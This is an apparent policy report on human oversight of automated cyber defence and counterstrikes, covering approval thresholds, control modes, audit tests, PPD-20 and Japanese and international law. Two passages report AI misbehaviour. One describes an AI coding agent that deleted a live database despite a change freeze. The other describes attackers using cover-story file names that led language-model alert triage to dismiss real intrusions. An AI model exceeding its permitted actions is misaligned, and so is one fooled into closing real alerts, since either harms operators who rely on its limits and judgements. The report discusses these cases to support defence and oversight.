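Programs limited to an equal reply could still escalate a conflict. In his testimony, Libicki points out that an attacker may misjudge the effect of his own attack in one way and the defender in another, and he compares the result to "playing tennis on a rock-strewn court". If each program tries to match the damage it has suffered but overestimates that damage by 20%, the tenth reply will be about six times as severe as the original attack.

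One government can shorten the chain of responses without its rival's agreement. In a hypothetical case, the rival's machine responds with probability 0.9, while a person in the grid operator's government approves only three in ten of that government's responses after the first. The expected total, counting the first response, falls from 10 to about 2.6.

It is uncertain whether real systems would behave like this. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that predictions of "flash wars" between AI systems have not been tested. In two exercises in 2023, CSIS put 29 experienced national security officials and analysts through an invented crisis between nuclear powers. Players who were told how far the rival had adopted AI did not handle the crisis significantly differently from those left uncertain, though with so few players, only a large effect would have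 shown up. More importantly, people chose every response, so the exercises did not put one automatic system against another. CSIS expects leaders to keep people in the loop during a crisis, which would help, but planners still have to decide whether to do so.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* cites optimists who could argue in 2020 that no cyberattack had yet led a state to respond with conventional weapons. This suggests that *q* has been low while people have been deciding, but it is weak evidence of what *q* would be if programs were deciding on both sides.

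CSIS does share one concern about automation, that strikes on a rival's military networks could blind the rival and set off an automatic nuclear launch system like the Soviet "Dead Hand". According to Feaver and Geers, Dead Hand provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. A counterstrike on the rented servers would carry a similar risk if the rival also used them for early warning.

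### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automatic systems have already reacted to each other at speed in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The E-mini, a contract that tracks the share prices of 500 large American companies, fell with them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how one large automated program rapidly sold E-minis in a market already under pressure.

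FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings. From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m., one trading program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts. Longer-term investors as a group sold about 80,000 and bought only about 50,000, leaving other traders to absorb the difference. Fast trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. The price fell 5% in about four and a half minutes.

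At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *Flash Crash on May 6, 2010* (2011) reports that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but that the exchange completed no trades. Selling eased and buyers returned. Duffy (2010), representing the exchange, told the Senate that the contract reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

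The exchange paused the market automatically, and this worked because it briefly stopped everyone's programs instead of adding another trade. The programs may not have malfunctioned, either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Two counterstrike programs could likewise work as designed and still produce a result that neither government wanted.

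The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was enough because buyers who stood to gain from low prices were waiting. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. In a pause between hostile states, there is no equivalent group with an incentive to bring things back to normal. One side may use the time to check its facts while the other prepares a better attack.

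The bigger difference is that every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop them all. The exchange also refused orders that were too large or too far from the current price, limits that the CFTC, the American futures regulator, lists among the existing protections. Afterwards the SEC, the stock market regulator, worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares. Two rival states have no shared exchange or regulator that could stop their exchange of attacks, and each sets its own limits, probably in secret. Nor can anyone cancel the erasure of a hospital's records the next day, as markets can with mistaken trades.

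In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a direct phone line between senior officials for crises that began with cyberattacks. It is the closest thing to a shared way of pausing an exchange of counterstrikes, but two automated systems could launch several at each other before the officials had time to talk. Each government would therefore have to build a pause into its own system, for example by letting the software launch one counterstrike and then requiring a person to approve any more.

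## Choosing which responses wait for a person

A planner may want software to isolate infected computers automatically, but want a person to approve any attack on a foreign server. To justify that difference, and to decide about the many responses in between, the planner has to compare the harm that waiting would allow if the attack is real with the harm that a person's review would prevent if it isn't.

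### Comparing the two expected losses

Suppose an alarm goes off and software proposes a response. The table lists what the planner has to estimate, with invented figures for two responses in the grid example. Losses are in arbitrary points.

| Symbol | Meaning | Isolating grid computers | Disabling the rented servers after containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D*(a) | Loss if the response stops the attack at machine speed | 1 | 10 |
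| *D*(h) | Loss if it stops the attack at human speed | 40 | 12 |
| *M* | Loss if nothing stops the attack | 100 | 20 |
| *F* | Cost of responding to a false alarm | 2 | 500 |
| *s* | Chance that a reviewer approves a right response | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *f* | Chance that a reviewer approves a wrong response | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right. If the software acts without asking, the expected loss is

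*pD*(a) + (1 − *p*)*F*

If it asks first, the reviewer may refuse a response that was needed, in which case the attack runs on, or approve one that wasn't. The expected loss is then

*p*[*sD*(h) + (1 − *s*)*M*] + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Automation is better when the first total is smaller, which happens when

*p*[*sD*(h) + (1 − *s*)*M* − *D*(a)] > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*F*

The left side is the extra damage that results from asking a person first when the attack is real. The right side is the harm the reviewer prevents by refusing responses to false alarms.

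Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. Their test assumes the harms and benefits are the same whoever decides, but in a cyberattack they differ because the attack keeps doing damage while a person decides.

For the grid computers, the expression in square brackets is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 42, and (1 − *f*)*F* is 1.8. Automation is better when 42*p* exceeds 1.8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 4%. Even if 19 alarms in 20 are false, the operator loses less by isolating the computers at once.

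For the rented servers, the same expression is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 20 − 10 = 2.4, and (1 − *f*)*F* is 450, so the software should act alone only if *p* is above about 99.5%.

The severe harm a mistake would cause explains much of the gap, but containment matters too. If the operator had contained nothing, waiting might do as much harm as it does in the first case, with *D*(h) at 40 and *M* at 100. The threshold for hitting the servers automatically would then be about 93%, so the government would tolerate a 7% chance of error instead of 0.5%. Containing the attack first reduces the harm from waiting from 33 points to 2.4, and the government can use the wait to find out who else depends on the servers.

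The formula leaves out a third option, doing nothing, which is sometimes better. Its expected loss is *pM*. With the figures above, the operator should ignore an alarm about its own computers if *p* is below about 0.35%, ask a person between 0.35% and 4%, and let the software act above that. For the servers, the government should do nothing below about 87% and ask a person between 87% and 99.5%. Below 87%, a reviewer who approves one wrong strike in ten would do more harm than good on average.

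This matters most when the reviewer approves everything. Then *f* is 1, the right side of the formula is zero, and automation appears better because asking only adds delay. That conclusion is sound for isolating a laptop, but for the servers, automation and a reviewer who approves everything are both bad options, and automation would only be the faster one.

### How often the alarm is right

People tend to overestimate *p*. Suppose a network produces a million events, 10 of which belong to attacks, and a detector catches 99% of the attack events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so *p* is about 1%.

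*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this calculation for a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. With the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector missed nothing. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 records. At that rate, missing 30% of intrusions would lower the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do, because attacks are rare.

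At 1%, the grid operator should ask a person before isolating anything. But if the million events arrive in a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking about 1,000 alarms would occupy more than ten engineers for a full shift, so the operator needs to improve its evidence before its approval process.

A second detector can raise *p*. If it is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms 9.8 of the 9.9 true alarms and only one of the 1,000 false ones. When both detectors agree, *p* is about 91%, which is far above the 4% needed to isolate computers automatically but well short of the 99.5% needed to disable the servers.

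An operator without a second detector may be able to delay responding while more evidence arrives. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses these waiting-time policies for systems where hackers are a tiny share of users. Waiting is more suitable for a suspicious login than for software that is already erasing files.

### What the calculation leaves out

The harm from a wrong response, *F*, is hard to estimate even for small actions. In interviews with security staff for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one participant thought automated actions were too risky. Another thought delay was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. On the grid, both could be right, because a billing clerk can wait until morning to get back into an account but an engineer restoring power after a storm can't.

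*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) shows one way to get usable figures. An outside party involved in designing the network scored each type of computer from 1 to 5 for how much its availability mattered. The defender loses that score for every time step a computer is shut down, and half that score for every time step its outside connections are restricted. The penalty for a mistake therefore grows until someone reverses it.

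For servers abroad, *F* may depend almost entirely on a rare disaster. If 99 wrong strikes in 100 each do 20 points of harm and the other does 48,000 because the rival mobilises, the average is about 500. A government could carry out dozens of wrong strikes without provoking a mobilisation and conclude that *F* is 20. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* warns that automated defensive actions that make technical sense can have effects across borders. Engineers are badly placed to estimate those effects.

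A planner can test whether such uncertainty changes the decision. If *F* for the grid computers is really 20 instead of 2, the threshold rises from 4% to 30%, still well below the 91% that two agreeing detectors provide. If *F* for the servers is really 50 instead of 500, the threshold falls only to about 95%, still above that 91%. With these figures, a tenfold error in *F* changes neither decision. A government that cared more about the worst case than the average would have further reason to require human approval for the servers.

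Detectors may also make the same mistakes. A large backup job can look like an attack to both a file monitor and a network monitor. If the second detector confirms 100 of the first one's 1,000 false alarms instead of one, *p* falls from 91% to about 9%. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring shared failures by dividing how often two systems fail together by how often they would if their failures were independent. He applies this ratio to AI systems that write software and others that check it, but it also works for false alarms, and here it would be 100. Ghanem also warns that buying from two vendors is weak evidence of independence, because their models may have learned from the same public data. A maintenance calendar may be a better second source than another AI model.

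The formula treats *p* as fixed, but attackers can change it. At a threshold of 99.5%, one framed attack for every 187 real ones is enough to make an automatic strike on the servers unjustified. Attackers can also make real attacks look harmless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on language models that decide whether a security alert deserves attention. An AI attacker could change only text that a real intruder would control, such as a program's file name, and saw only the verdict. Cover stories worked best, such as a name suggesting a debugging session that engineers had authorised. After one attempt, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite dismissed 22% of the cases it had previously kept open, and within eight attempts it dismissed 56%. The 56% fell to 30% under a fixed rule that let the model dismiss an alert only when it was at least 90% confident and the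 risk score was below 0.9.

Reviewers vary too. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes research in which people got worse at recognising malicious emails as these became rarer, so *s* may be lowest on a network that hasn't seen an attack for a year. It also describes an experiment in which knowing the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. That is a reason to give the decision to one of the grid operator's own engineers instead of a contractor who watches fifty networks.

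Finally, an automated system can do harm by wrongly dismissing an alert. Canale simulated 73 attacks on a large company. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Canale then let a language model isolate suspects immediately when it was confident, close alerts it considered harmless and pass the rest to a person. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the number of reviews fell from 76 a day to 6. However, the defenders contained only 17 attacks, because the model had closed alerts about real attacks.

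About 2 of the model's 16 isolations a day were mistakes, for example when it cut off an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Under the costs assumed above, being right seven times in eight is more than enough to justify isolating computers. The damage came from the alerts the model closed. The grid operator could let software isolate computers without approval but still send a person the alerts it would dismiss, though this would lose much of the saving in staff time.

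### Five modes of control

The formula contrasts acting alone with asking, but there are useful arrangements on either side of that line.

| Mode | If nobody answers | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The action happens | Discard a flood of traffic aimed at the page for reporting power cuts |
| Automatic with undo | The action happens, and staff can reverse it afterwards | Isolate an office computer |
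| Veto window | The action happens when the time runs out | Restart a control-room display after switching to a spare |
| Approval | Nothing happens, unless the plan names another default | Cut the link between the offices and the control network |
| Forbidden | Nothing happens, because the software lacks the means | Disable the rented servers |

An undo button can reduce the harm from a mistaken response. If engineers usually spot and reverse a mistaken isolation in a quarter of the time it would otherwise last, *F* falls from 2 to about 0.5, and the threshold for automation falls from 4% to about 1%. This depends on someone promptly checking the list of automatic actions, which Microsoft Defender shows in its "Action center".

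A veto window, a countdown during which a person can cancel an automatic action, helps only if someone is watching. If an engineer sees the countdown on three nights in ten and cancels 90% of the wrong actions on those nights, the window stops 27% of wrong actions overall. It also delays every correct action. It works best where the person affected is already at the screen and knows something the software doesn't.

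*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes a demonstration program built by the Dutch research organisation TNO and modelled on naval radar and air traffic control, with a main system and a simpler spare. Software periodically restarts each system from a clean copy, which removes some kinds of malicious code. Before restarting the main system, the software can show the user a countdown with buttons for "execute now" and "postpone", then switch to the spare. If the user is already relying on the spare, the software treats this as a sign of danger and delays restarting the spare. The user can't postpone restarts forever, because malicious code could then stay in memory for as long as the user was busy.

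Commercial products offer similar choices, but planners should check what the labels mean. Defender lets customers set full, semi-automatic or no automated response for each group of devices. The semi-automatic setting requires approval for some repairs, but according to Microsoft's instructions, it still allows automatic attack disruption without approval. A grid operator that chose this setting could not rely on an engineer approving every disconnection.

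Forbidding an action means removing the software's ability to take it, because an instruction alone isn't enough. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving its backups and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

### Action envelopes

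A planner who has chosen a mode for each response still has to set the limits. An action envelope is the set of actions a machine may take without approval, and the limits on them. Ghanem proposes it for decisions that can't wait for a person, such as isolating a computer that is sending out stolen data. An accountable person defines the envelope beforehand. The machine can take any action inside it immediately, and staff audit a sample of those actions later. Any action outside it needs approval, and the machine can't take it if there is no time to get approval.

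The grid operator's envelope might let software isolate up to twenty office computers at a time, for four hours each, but never a computer in the control room. The engineer no longer approves each disconnection, because someone senior has already decided that losing twenty office computers for four hours to a false alarm is acceptable.

Ghanem judges each action by how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly staff can undo the action, whether there is time for a proper review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the information behind the decision. Blocking an address can be automatic if the block expires by itself. Isolating a computer that runs a live service needs a person's approval unless staff have tested a way to restore it automatically. Only a person may change the envelope itself.

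These tests are strict when applied to the rented servers. A mistake could do great harm, the attacker chose the servers, and nobody has an independent way to check quickly who is behind them, so on Ghanem's scale the machine could only advise.

Ghanem is less clear about irreversible actions. His text defines actions inside the envelope as those the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time, but his table of rules also admits urgent actions that have a good independent check, even if nobody can undo them. The rule in the text is stricter and safer for a grid, because an independent check can correctly confirm an attack without detecting that a hospital depends on the equipment. Ghanem wrote the framework for software and says that physical systems, where reversal is often impossible, need separate treatment.

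A planner can also test whether an action is reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must write a script for undoing each action it proposes, and the system blocks irreversible actions until a person approves them. Before containing an attack, the system tries the action on a simplified software copy of the network to see whether it would cause other failures. Such a copy might show that isolating one login server would lock the engineers out of six substations, but only if its builders knew about the connection.

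### SecODD and its audit tests

Rules for self-driving cars often let a car drive itself only in certain conditions, such as on motorways in good weather. Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain (ODD). *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, October 2026) adapts the idea to automated cyber defence.

An organisation defines its "Security ODD" by listing the systems the software may touch, the times when it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved and the responses it may use. In one example for a company, the software may slow traffic or isolate a single computer, but may not cancel everyone's passwords. It may act in normal supervised operation, but not during maintenance or a large data migration, when harmless activity can look like an attack. An organisation can also declare exceptions. For example, the software might temporarily be allowed to isolate a computer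 it normally has to leave alone if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the systems reporting them are trustworthy.

The software is always in one of four states: advising, taking reversible actions, taking high-impact actions that people have authorised beforehand, or halted. Kang and colleagues also want organisations to use staff rotas and records of past alerts to estimate the chance that a qualified person could override an action in time. This estimate is useful, but it only measures whether someone could step in, and an engineer who could refuse actions may still approve them all.

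After an incident, an auditor applies four pass/fail tests:

| Test | Passes if | What the grid operator could show |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The action was within the declared limits or a declared exception | The envelope in force at 02:12 that night |
| Evidence | At least 95% of the required records are available | The alert, the software version, the commands and any override, in a log the software can't alter |
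| Human control | In 95% of cases a person can override within the set time, and two people approved any action in the highest-impact class | Results of override drills, and both names |
| Recovery | Staff have rehearsed reversing the action or falling back to a safe state | The date of the last rehearsal and how long it took |

Kang and colleagues apply the tests to two invented failures. In one, software detects thousands of files being renamed on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of a bulk data migration that staff had approved, and the isolation takes down a service for customers. The evidence, human-control and recovery tests pass, but the scope test fails because the software had no information about the migration. Kang and colleagues recommend that the software advise rather than act when it lacks current information about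 planned changes, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before it acts.

In the other case, the clocks on some systems drift during maintenance, so time-based login codes stop working. The software mistakes the failed logins for an attack on passwords, cancels credentials across the organisation, and alerts a person only afterwards. This response fails the scope and human-control tests. The review also finds that nobody had capped how many accounts the software could lock. Kang and colleagues would stop the software from cancelling credentials organisation-wide but let it take smaller steps, such as slowing login attempts or asking users for extra proof of identity.

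The tests are more reliable for finding a missing safeguard than for judging a decision. The migration case passes three of the four tests even though customers lost service, because a rehearsed reversal can't restore the hours already lost. Kang and colleagues invented the facts of each case and decided which tests it passed, and they describe the thresholds as defaults for each operator to adjust.

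They also list seven conditions an organisation should meet before claiming it took due care. It has to declare the scope, provide for human review, have outsiders test the system, keep tamper-evident logs, install safety updates on time, rehearse overrides, and report incidents to the authorities after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. They call these conditions a "safe harbor", but meeting them gives no legal immunity.

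### Limits to build in

The decision formula evaluates each alarm separately, so it doesn't account for the danger of many mistakes at once. Isolating one healthy computer does the grid operator little harm, but isolating all three thousand would halt its operations. Each automatic response therefore needs a rate cap.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) caps what a defending program may do in a simulated network. The program may rebuild up to 50 computers per run and take up to 10 disruptive actions without clear evidence of an attack. Firewall changes are also capped. In real use, the software would pass control to people when it reached a cap. A simulator can count mistaken responses immediately, but an operator usually learns of them later, so the operator's cap has to cover all responses of a given type. An attacker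 might trigger false alarms to exhaust the cap before the real attack. Separate caps for each site would limit the damage, and the software should wake someone when it reaches any of them.

Automatic responses should expire, as Defender's isolations do, unless a person renews them. The permission to act automatically should also expire, so that broad powers granted during the military crisis aren't still in force two years later.

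Some systems need protection from automated responses. For the grid operator, these might include the control-room displays, the emergency account and the link that carries substation readings. Finner and colleagues go further and suggest suppressing a response when an organisation badly needs a system, even if that system is probably compromised, such as the radar on a ship in danger. A grid operator might make the same choice about a display during a storm, but a named person should make it because it leaves the attacker in place. Microsoft warns that excluding a group of devices from automated responses also affects automated investigation of those devices.

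Staff also need a way to stop the software. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for this, because an attacker who controls the network may block a stop command sent through it. The grid operator could have a button on the engineer's screen and a physical switch that cuts the software's access to the firewall. Ghanem recommends timing the stop in drills. The operator must also decide what happens to the software's existing actions when it is stopped. If stopping it releases every isolated computer, an engineer who stops it over one mistake could reconnect three hundred infected machines. A safer stop prevents new actions and leaves existing ones in place until someone reviews them.

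The plan should state what happens when nobody answers. If office computers are losing data, the software could call the shift engineer, call a deputy after two minutes and isolate the computers after four. For cutting the control network's link, it could keep calling people and leave the link connected until someone approves. It should never launch a counterstrike without approval. The log should record refusals, unanswered requests and approved actions that failed as separate outcomes. As Huynh and colleagues point out, a firewall error can stop an approved block from taking effect, and nobody should later mistake that failure for an administrator's refusal.

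## Writing the authority to respond in advance

Someone must sign a permission before software may isolate a computer at 2 a.m. or a minister may disable a foreign server. Governments rarely publish these permissions. One of the most detailed public examples is an American directive that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

### Network defence and effects elsewhere

President Obama signed *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, also called Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), in October 2012. It separates "network defense" from operations that have effects outside the government's own networks.

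Network defence is protective work on a computer or network, done by its owner or with the owner's consent, and never involves entering a system without authorisation. A "cyber effects operation" is an operation meant to disrupt, manipulate or destroy something outside government networks. It is defensive if it protects against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack, and offensive otherwise.

Under these definitions, the owner's consent matters more than geography. Military specialists are doing network defence if the grid operator invites them to isolate its computers. If they enter the same computers uninvited, they are carrying out an effects operation, even though they have touched nothing abroad. Disabling the rented servers during the attack would be a defensive effects operation, while disabling them a week later as punishment would be an offensive one.

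PPD-20 reserved defensive effects operations mainly for cases where network defence or the police could not stop the threat in time. Officials had to use the least intrusive method that would work. They also had to make all reasonable efforts to identify the adversary, the owner and location of the target, and anyone else the operation might affect.

### Emergency Cyber Actions

Any operation "reasonably likely" to have significant consequences needed the president's specific approval. Those consequences included deaths, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy.

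PPD-20 also provided for attacks that left no time to reach the president. The secretary of defense could order an "Emergency Cyber Action", and so could the head of another department that already had the legal authority for such operations. The action had to be a defensive one, and the official had to determine that it met seven conditions:

| Condition | What the official would need to know in the grid example |
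|---|---|
| Self-defence requires it, to prevent imminent deaths or significant damage with lasting national impact | Could the erasures cause a long power cut, or only delay some bills? |
| Network defence and the police would be too weak or too late, and no previously approved action would be more appropriate | Has containment failed, and has anyone reached the hosting company? |
| It is reasonably likely not to have significant consequences | How would the rival react? |
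| It is nonlethal in purpose, action and consequence | Does a hospital use the servers? |
| Its size, scope and duration are no more than the threat requires | Can the military stop one program and leave the rest of the server running? |
| Other departments have coordinated on it, when practicable | Is an intelligence agency secretly watching the same servers? |
| It complies with the constitution, the law and presidential orders | Has a lawyer checked this kind of action? |

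The third condition is stricter than the general rule. PPD-20 does not define "reasonably likely" numerically, but suppose it means a chance of at least 70%. Under the general rule, an operation would need the president's approval if it had at least a 70% chance of significant consequences. An emergency action would need at least a 70% chance of avoiding them. An operation with a 50% chance of significant consequences would not need approval under the general rule, but it would be too risky to qualify as an emergency action. An official who did not know who else used the servers would struggle to claim a 70% chance of avoiding such consequences, which would make emergency action harder to justify.

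A strike with a 1% chance of making the rival mobilise its army would still pass this test. A planner worried about that 1% needs a separate clause that forbids certain targets or effects, however unlikely the worst outcome.

The official had to report the action to the president, through the national security advisor, as soon as feasible. Other departments had to be told as soon as possible afterwards if there had been no time to coordinate with them. PPD-20 also ordered departments to prepare communications, training and exercises for these emergencies, and to report every year on how they had used effects operations and how well those operations had worked.

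All of this gave advance authority to officials, not machines. Like Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, it let a subordinate act when the president could not. An official who decided to act could presumably have used automated tools to do so, but PPD-20 has no provision for software to judge whether the conditions for acting are met.

### Dempsey's playbook

About three weeks after the leak, General Martin Dempsey, then the highest-ranking American officer, discussed the government's plans at a public event, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Defending the Nation at Network Speed* (2013). He said the president had signed a directive, presumably PPD-20, setting out what each part of the government would do in a serious cyberattack. He called this a playbook. The Pentagon had written emergency procedures under the directive and was drafting the first update in seven years to its cyber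 rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how forces may act.

He illustrated the approach with an attack on essential services by a foreign botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one controller. The military would first have to learn of the attack, perhaps from the targeted company. The first response would be to block it. If that failed, the playbook response might be to disable that particular botnet, in proportion to the attack. Anything wider would require consultation between departments and higher-level authority.

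Dempsey compared the playbook to the American procedure for a hijacked airliner. The aviation authority tracks the aircraft and alerts the military, and officials on a conference call pass authority from one agency to the next until it reaches someone who may have to order an interception. Such a call may be fast enough for an aircraft with half an hour left to fly, but it would be hard to finish in the seven minutes NotPetya took to spread through Maersk's network.

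He also said that field commanders could use cyber tools only to gather intelligence and defend themselves, and that the authority to attack belonged at the highest levels of government. He was "very concerned" about private companies that hack back, because another country might treat their operations as hostile acts and the United States could end up in a conflict.

### Faster approval and private operators

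Critics of PPD-20 thought its interdepartmental reviews delayed operations unnecessarily, while supporters valued them as a way to think through the repercussions. In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is classified, though officials have described parts of it. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* quotes Grant Schneider, a White House cybersecurity official, who called the new process "far more streamlined". He said it gave decision-makers more authority but kept an interdepartmental review.

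In a 2020 speech, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, said the memorandum lets the president delegate well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The time saving apparently comes from settling the limits of a type of operation in advance, so the secretary does not have to seek approval for each operation. Schneider gave no figure for the time saved.

A newer American programme is deliberately slower. The White House's August 2026 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, lets vetted private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government control. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. A company that exceeds the approved limits, for instance by hitting an American's computer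 by mistake, must stop and notify the government immediately.

The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. This restriction is narrower than PPD-20's, which also covered retaliation, damage to property and harm to foreign relations. Other departments may still raise those concerns when they coordinate on an operation.

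Under the memorandum, officials must also assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction, unless they have clear intelligence that it is. This assumption may be sensible for fraud gangs, but in the grid example it would lead officials to treat the people renting the servers as criminals. An operation meant to disrupt a gang might then hit a rival state's military during a crisis. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and attribution.

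### The missing American rules for AI agents

In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026), the White House promises to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption can mean acting on other people's systems. The strategy doesn't specify who would approve an agent's operations, or whether an agent could start one without approval.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't settle this either, because it excludes cyber capabilities. A program that disables servers would still need a lawful order, but the rules for giving one may be in classified documents.

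Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* proposes a rule for the most capable agents, which can run a whole campaign by themselves. High-risk offensive operations using them would need executive-level authorisation and a written risk assessment, as covert action already does. Because a written assessment takes time, the rule would in practice exclude an instant counterstrike. The paper also urges states to promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems.

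### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has put much more of its procedure into public law. In May 2025, its parliament passed two acts that let the police and the military (the Self-Defense Forces) enter and neutralise computers used in an attack. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) describes the procedure in the bill shortly before it became law.

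The head of the national police designates trained officers who may act when they detect a suspected attack and immediate action is needed to prevent serious harm. They need prior approval from an independent oversight commission. If the computer they are targeting is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister first. For a sophisticated foreign attack on the government or essential services, the prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces, also with the commission's approval.

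In an emergency, the police or military can act first and notify the commission afterwards. As the foundation describes the police procedure, the police can skip the commission's prior approval but must still talk with the foreign minister. PPD-20 was looser, requiring coordination with the State Department for an emergency action only when practicable.

That consultation is likely to be routine, because 99.4% of the attack traffic that Japanese agencies recorded came from overseas addresses, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Emergency operations that skip prior approval may become routine too, because an attack that justifies entering someone else's server will often be urgent. It would be useful for the commission to publish the share of operations that skip approval.

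The law is taking effect in stages. The oversight commission began work in April 2026, and the power to neutralise attacking servers took effect on 1 October. The government's power to collect and analyse communications data, which should help it find those servers, must take effect by 23 November 2027. Until then, the government will have to rely more on reports from companies and allies to find them.

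Before the commission opened, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* questioned how independent and effective it would be. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026) reports that the commission will assess whether the government's actions were appropriate.

The law allows action before an attack has done any damage. A senior official quoted in TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) compared this power to the ability to strike enemy bases. A rival that discovered Japanese officers had broken into one of its servers might see the intrusion the same way.

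### What international law allows

A government can authorise its own officials to disable a foreign server, but this doesn't make the act lawful towards the country where the server is. If that country consents, the problem largely disappears. Without consent, the government may need one of three legal justifications:

| Justification | When it applies | Must the target state be responsible? | Notice |
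|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Another state has broken an obligation towards the victim | Yes | A demand to stop, then notice and an offer to negotiate |
| Self-defence | An armed attack | Yes, though states disagree about attacks by private groups | An immediate report to the UN Security Council |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, with no other way to prevent it | No | No set procedure |

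A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. The rules are usually taken from a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. It must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible.

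Under the Commission's articles, a state that must act urgently can skip the notice and the offer to negotiate, but not the demand to stop. Some governments want more freedom. In 2018 the British attorney general said Britain did not accept that it must always give notice before taking a countermeasure. A government that wants to send a demand can draft it in advance and deliver it minutes after the attack begins.

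If criminals in the rival country attacked the grid for their own profit, the rival state would not normally be legally responsible unless it had directed or controlled them. A planner therefore needs evidence of who ordered the attack as well as who carried it out.

According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken assessment may have acted unlawfully, and would then owe reparation. An error in its software would be unlikely to excuse the state, because it chose to rely on the software.

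Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Many governments accept that a cyberattack could count as an armed attack if its effects resembled those of a physical one. A blackout that killed hospital patients might count, but erasing office computers probably would not.

A response authorised in advance must also rest on good evidence of who was responsible for the attack. American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for either attack. The court found the evidence about the mine suggestive but not conclusive. Investigators had physical wreckage to examine in that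 case, and it can be harder to establish who was responsible for a cyberattack.

Neither justification works well when the servers are in a neutral country. Even if the rival is guilty, a countermeasure against it does not excuse a breach of obligations towards that country. Governments disagree about whether disabling a server abroad always breaches these obligations. France treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate, while Britain has denied that such a separate rule exists.

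Necessity is a better justification for striking the rented servers because it does not depend on who is to blame, but its conditions are strict. The strike must be the only way to prevent the danger, so the claim fails if the hosting company would have shut the servers down on request. The strike also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the host country, so the government ordering it would have to know, for example, whether a hospital there used the servers.

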